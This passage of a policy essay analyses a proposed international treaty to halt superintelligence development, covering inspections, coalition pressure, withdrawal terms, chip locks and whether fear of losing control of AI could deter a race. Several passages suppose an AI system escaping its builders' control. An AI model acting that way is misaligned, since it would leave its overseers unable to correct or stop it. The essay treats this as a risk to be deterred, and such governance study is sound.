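To limit the violence, the draft would require a member that attacked to state publicly what would make it stop, and would bar it from using the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. This might reassure bystanders, but the country under attack may well no longer care what it promised. Scher and colleagues justify early attacks as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but many governments would dispute this reading because the article refers to an armed attack.

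The superpowers would also be the main enforcers and the main suspects. The draft allows inspectors to make a surprise visit to a suspected site only if the council agrees by consensus. As long as the United States and China are the council's only members, either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. A member may attack without the council's permission, so in the most important case, when a superpower is the suspect, the agreement falls back on mutual sabotage.

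B may care more about winning the race than about stopping A's project. It could use A's cheating to justify restarting its own programme, and could even exaggerate the evidence. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may one day compare the risk of a secret project with the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They answer that racing would also endanger the enforcer, and that leaders who understood this would keep the agreement. Delaney similarly argues that if China feared American superintelligence enough to attack, it would probably accept limits of its own, because attacking while racing ahead would only provoke the United States to escalate.

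### Pressure on smaller states

Middle powers have less reason than superpowers to join the AI race, because they would almost certainly lose. They could instead side with a superpower and hope that it still respects their sovereignty after it wins, but that wouldn't protect them if the superpower lost control of its AI. A coalition that could prevent anyone from building superintelligence might therefore appeal to them.

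The proposed agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its people. The European Union and India together would be close to that. Like the Montreal Protocol, the agreement would need a minimum size to take effect, so that no country would have to provoke a superpower alone. All members would jointly impose a known penalty for each step in dangerous AI research.

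A coalition of that size would still leave a superpower with many other trading partners. The United States, which produces a quarter of world output, could trade with countries that produce another 55%. The designers hope that the coalition would grow as membership became more valuable, and that one superpower might eventually join to isolate the other.

The main criticism of the plan is that the United States could break up the coalition by threatening its members one at a time. Suppose membership is worth 3 to each of ten countries, and American tariffs on one of them would cost it 10. Without help, that country would leave. If the other nine compensated it so that all ten shared the loss equally, each would lose 1 and stay. But if the United States imposed the same tariffs on all ten, each would lose 10, and sharing the losses would not help. Tariffs on all ten would cost the United States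 more, which gives a larger coalition some protection.

The designers concede that the first version of the plan doesn't fully solve this problem. They suggest heavy penalties for members that leave, although these would also make countries more reluctant to join. They rely most on governments being convinced that superintelligence would end either in catastrophe or in permanent rule by a foreign power, because a government that believed this would be hard to bribe or frighten.

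Economic pressure is most likely to work early, while superpowers still doubt that superintelligence is near. The designers accept that a superpower confident of total victory might endure even complete isolation. In that case, they would rely on a right to treat extremely dangerous AI research as an armed attack and respond with force. That would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state with weaker armies than its own. Their coalition could also cut the superpowers off from parts of the chip supply chain, especially if the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea joined. But Washington could pressure those three countries particularly hard, since it helps protect all of them.

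### Leaving openly

A country may leave the MIRI team's agreement if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must first spend 12 months winding down its chip clusters, a long notice period compared with the 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It must also give up its equipment for making advanced chips, and it has no right to such hardware afterwards.

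A long notice period gives little protection if the chips keep running. In Gan's model, a follower needs 12 months to catch up when a pause begins but less than six months two years later. It could then announce its withdrawal, resume training the same day and overtake its rival before the notice expired. The order in which inspectors shut down clusters would therefore matter more than the length of the notice. If they disabled the largest clusters in the first few weeks, a government that refused to let them in would reveal its intentions almost immediately.

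Scher and colleagues recognise how badly a withdrawal could go, and cite North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One of the drafters has since admitted having little confidence in the exact withdrawal terms, and expects countries to stay mainly because members could deny chips to any that left or disrupt their AI projects.

The draft mentions stronger options but does not adopt them. The United States and China could use off switches or foreign sites, as in Plan A. Members could also require all new chips to have locks that need regular approval from several governments. If a country left, the others would stop approving its chips.

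A lock that stops the chips unless other governments agree to keep them running makes the threat easier to believe, because nobody has to order an attack in the middle of a crisis. It also works by blocking the project, so it takes effect before the project succeeds. But a government might fear that its rivals would withhold approval in an unrelated dispute, when its economy or armed forces depended on the chips. That fear would give it a reason to hide some older chips without locks, or to refuse to join the agreement.

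### Could fear of losing control replace a large penalty?

The claim that no penalty can deter a country on the verge of victory depends on its leaders expecting to control what they build. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a rival has good reason to attack before it is finished, and losing control of it would be disastrous. They also warn that a race would undermine liberal democracy. A rational government that puts survival first should therefore value winning less than the phrase "decisive advantage" suggests.

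Invented numbers can illustrate how much a builder would have to fear losing control of its AI to be deterred. Suppose success is worth 20 if the builder keeps control, and losing control means a loss of 30. The loss from being caught is still 1.5.

| Chance of losing control | Expected gain from the project (G) | Chance of timely detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 93% |
| 10% | 15 | 91% |
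| 20% | 10 | 87% |
| 30% | 5 | 77% |
| 38% | 1 | 40% |
| 40% | 0 | None |

When the penalty is this small, fear of disaster makes little difference until it cancels nearly the whole gain. A 20% chance of disaster halves G but lowers the required chance of detection only from 93% to 87%. Fear is more useful when combined with a larger penalty. If inspectors have a 50% chance of finding the project in time, halving G reduces the additional penalty needed from 18.5 to 8.5.

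The result also depends on how bad leaders think a disaster would be. If they put the chance of losing control at 10%, the danger cancels the gain only if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments stop. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed people at every task. Most people would probably consider extinction more than nine times as bad as their country's dominance would be good. But governments accepted some risk of nuclear war for decades, so leaders may not weigh catastrophe the way most people would.

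Governments could also lower G without relying on fear. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drives an all-out race. It proposes greater resilience, inspired by the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, similarly prefers restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. If a country could survive its rival's breakout and recover, the breakout would be less decisive and the rival would need less deterring. Resilience doesn't require anyone to bomb a nuclear power, though nobody knows how well it would work against superintelligence.

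Fear of losing control of AI would keep both countries in an agreement only if their leaders believed that a hurried system was likely to escape its builder's control, even if their own engineers built it. Many governments could believe that a rival's laboratory was reckless without believing the same of their own. Leaders would also have to believe that no weaker, controllable system could be decisive, because an AI that could disable a rival's defences but still followed orders would bring the full gain with much less danger.

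The danger of AI would deter leaders only if they feared a catastrophe more than losing the race. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". If a government regards a rival's victory as no better than extinction, the danger of AI gives it no reason to stop while the rival is still racing.

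Each side would also have to know that the other shared these beliefs. If only B fears superintelligence, A is still tempted to cheat, although B's threat to attack becomes more believable. If only A fears it, A may hold back for its own sake, but B has less reason to enforce the agreement or keep it. If neither fears it, a decisive advantage looks worth having, and an attack to prevent loss of control looks absurd. If both fear it, threats are most believable but also least needed, because each side may hold back for its own sake.

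A frightening accident might convince both governments of the danger at once. But Rendall and colleagues worry that apparent success in controlling advanced AI could have the opposite effect, just as decades without nuclear war have made people complacent about deterrence. If developers fixed the fault and the next system behaved well, leaders could become less afraid as they got close to decisive AI.
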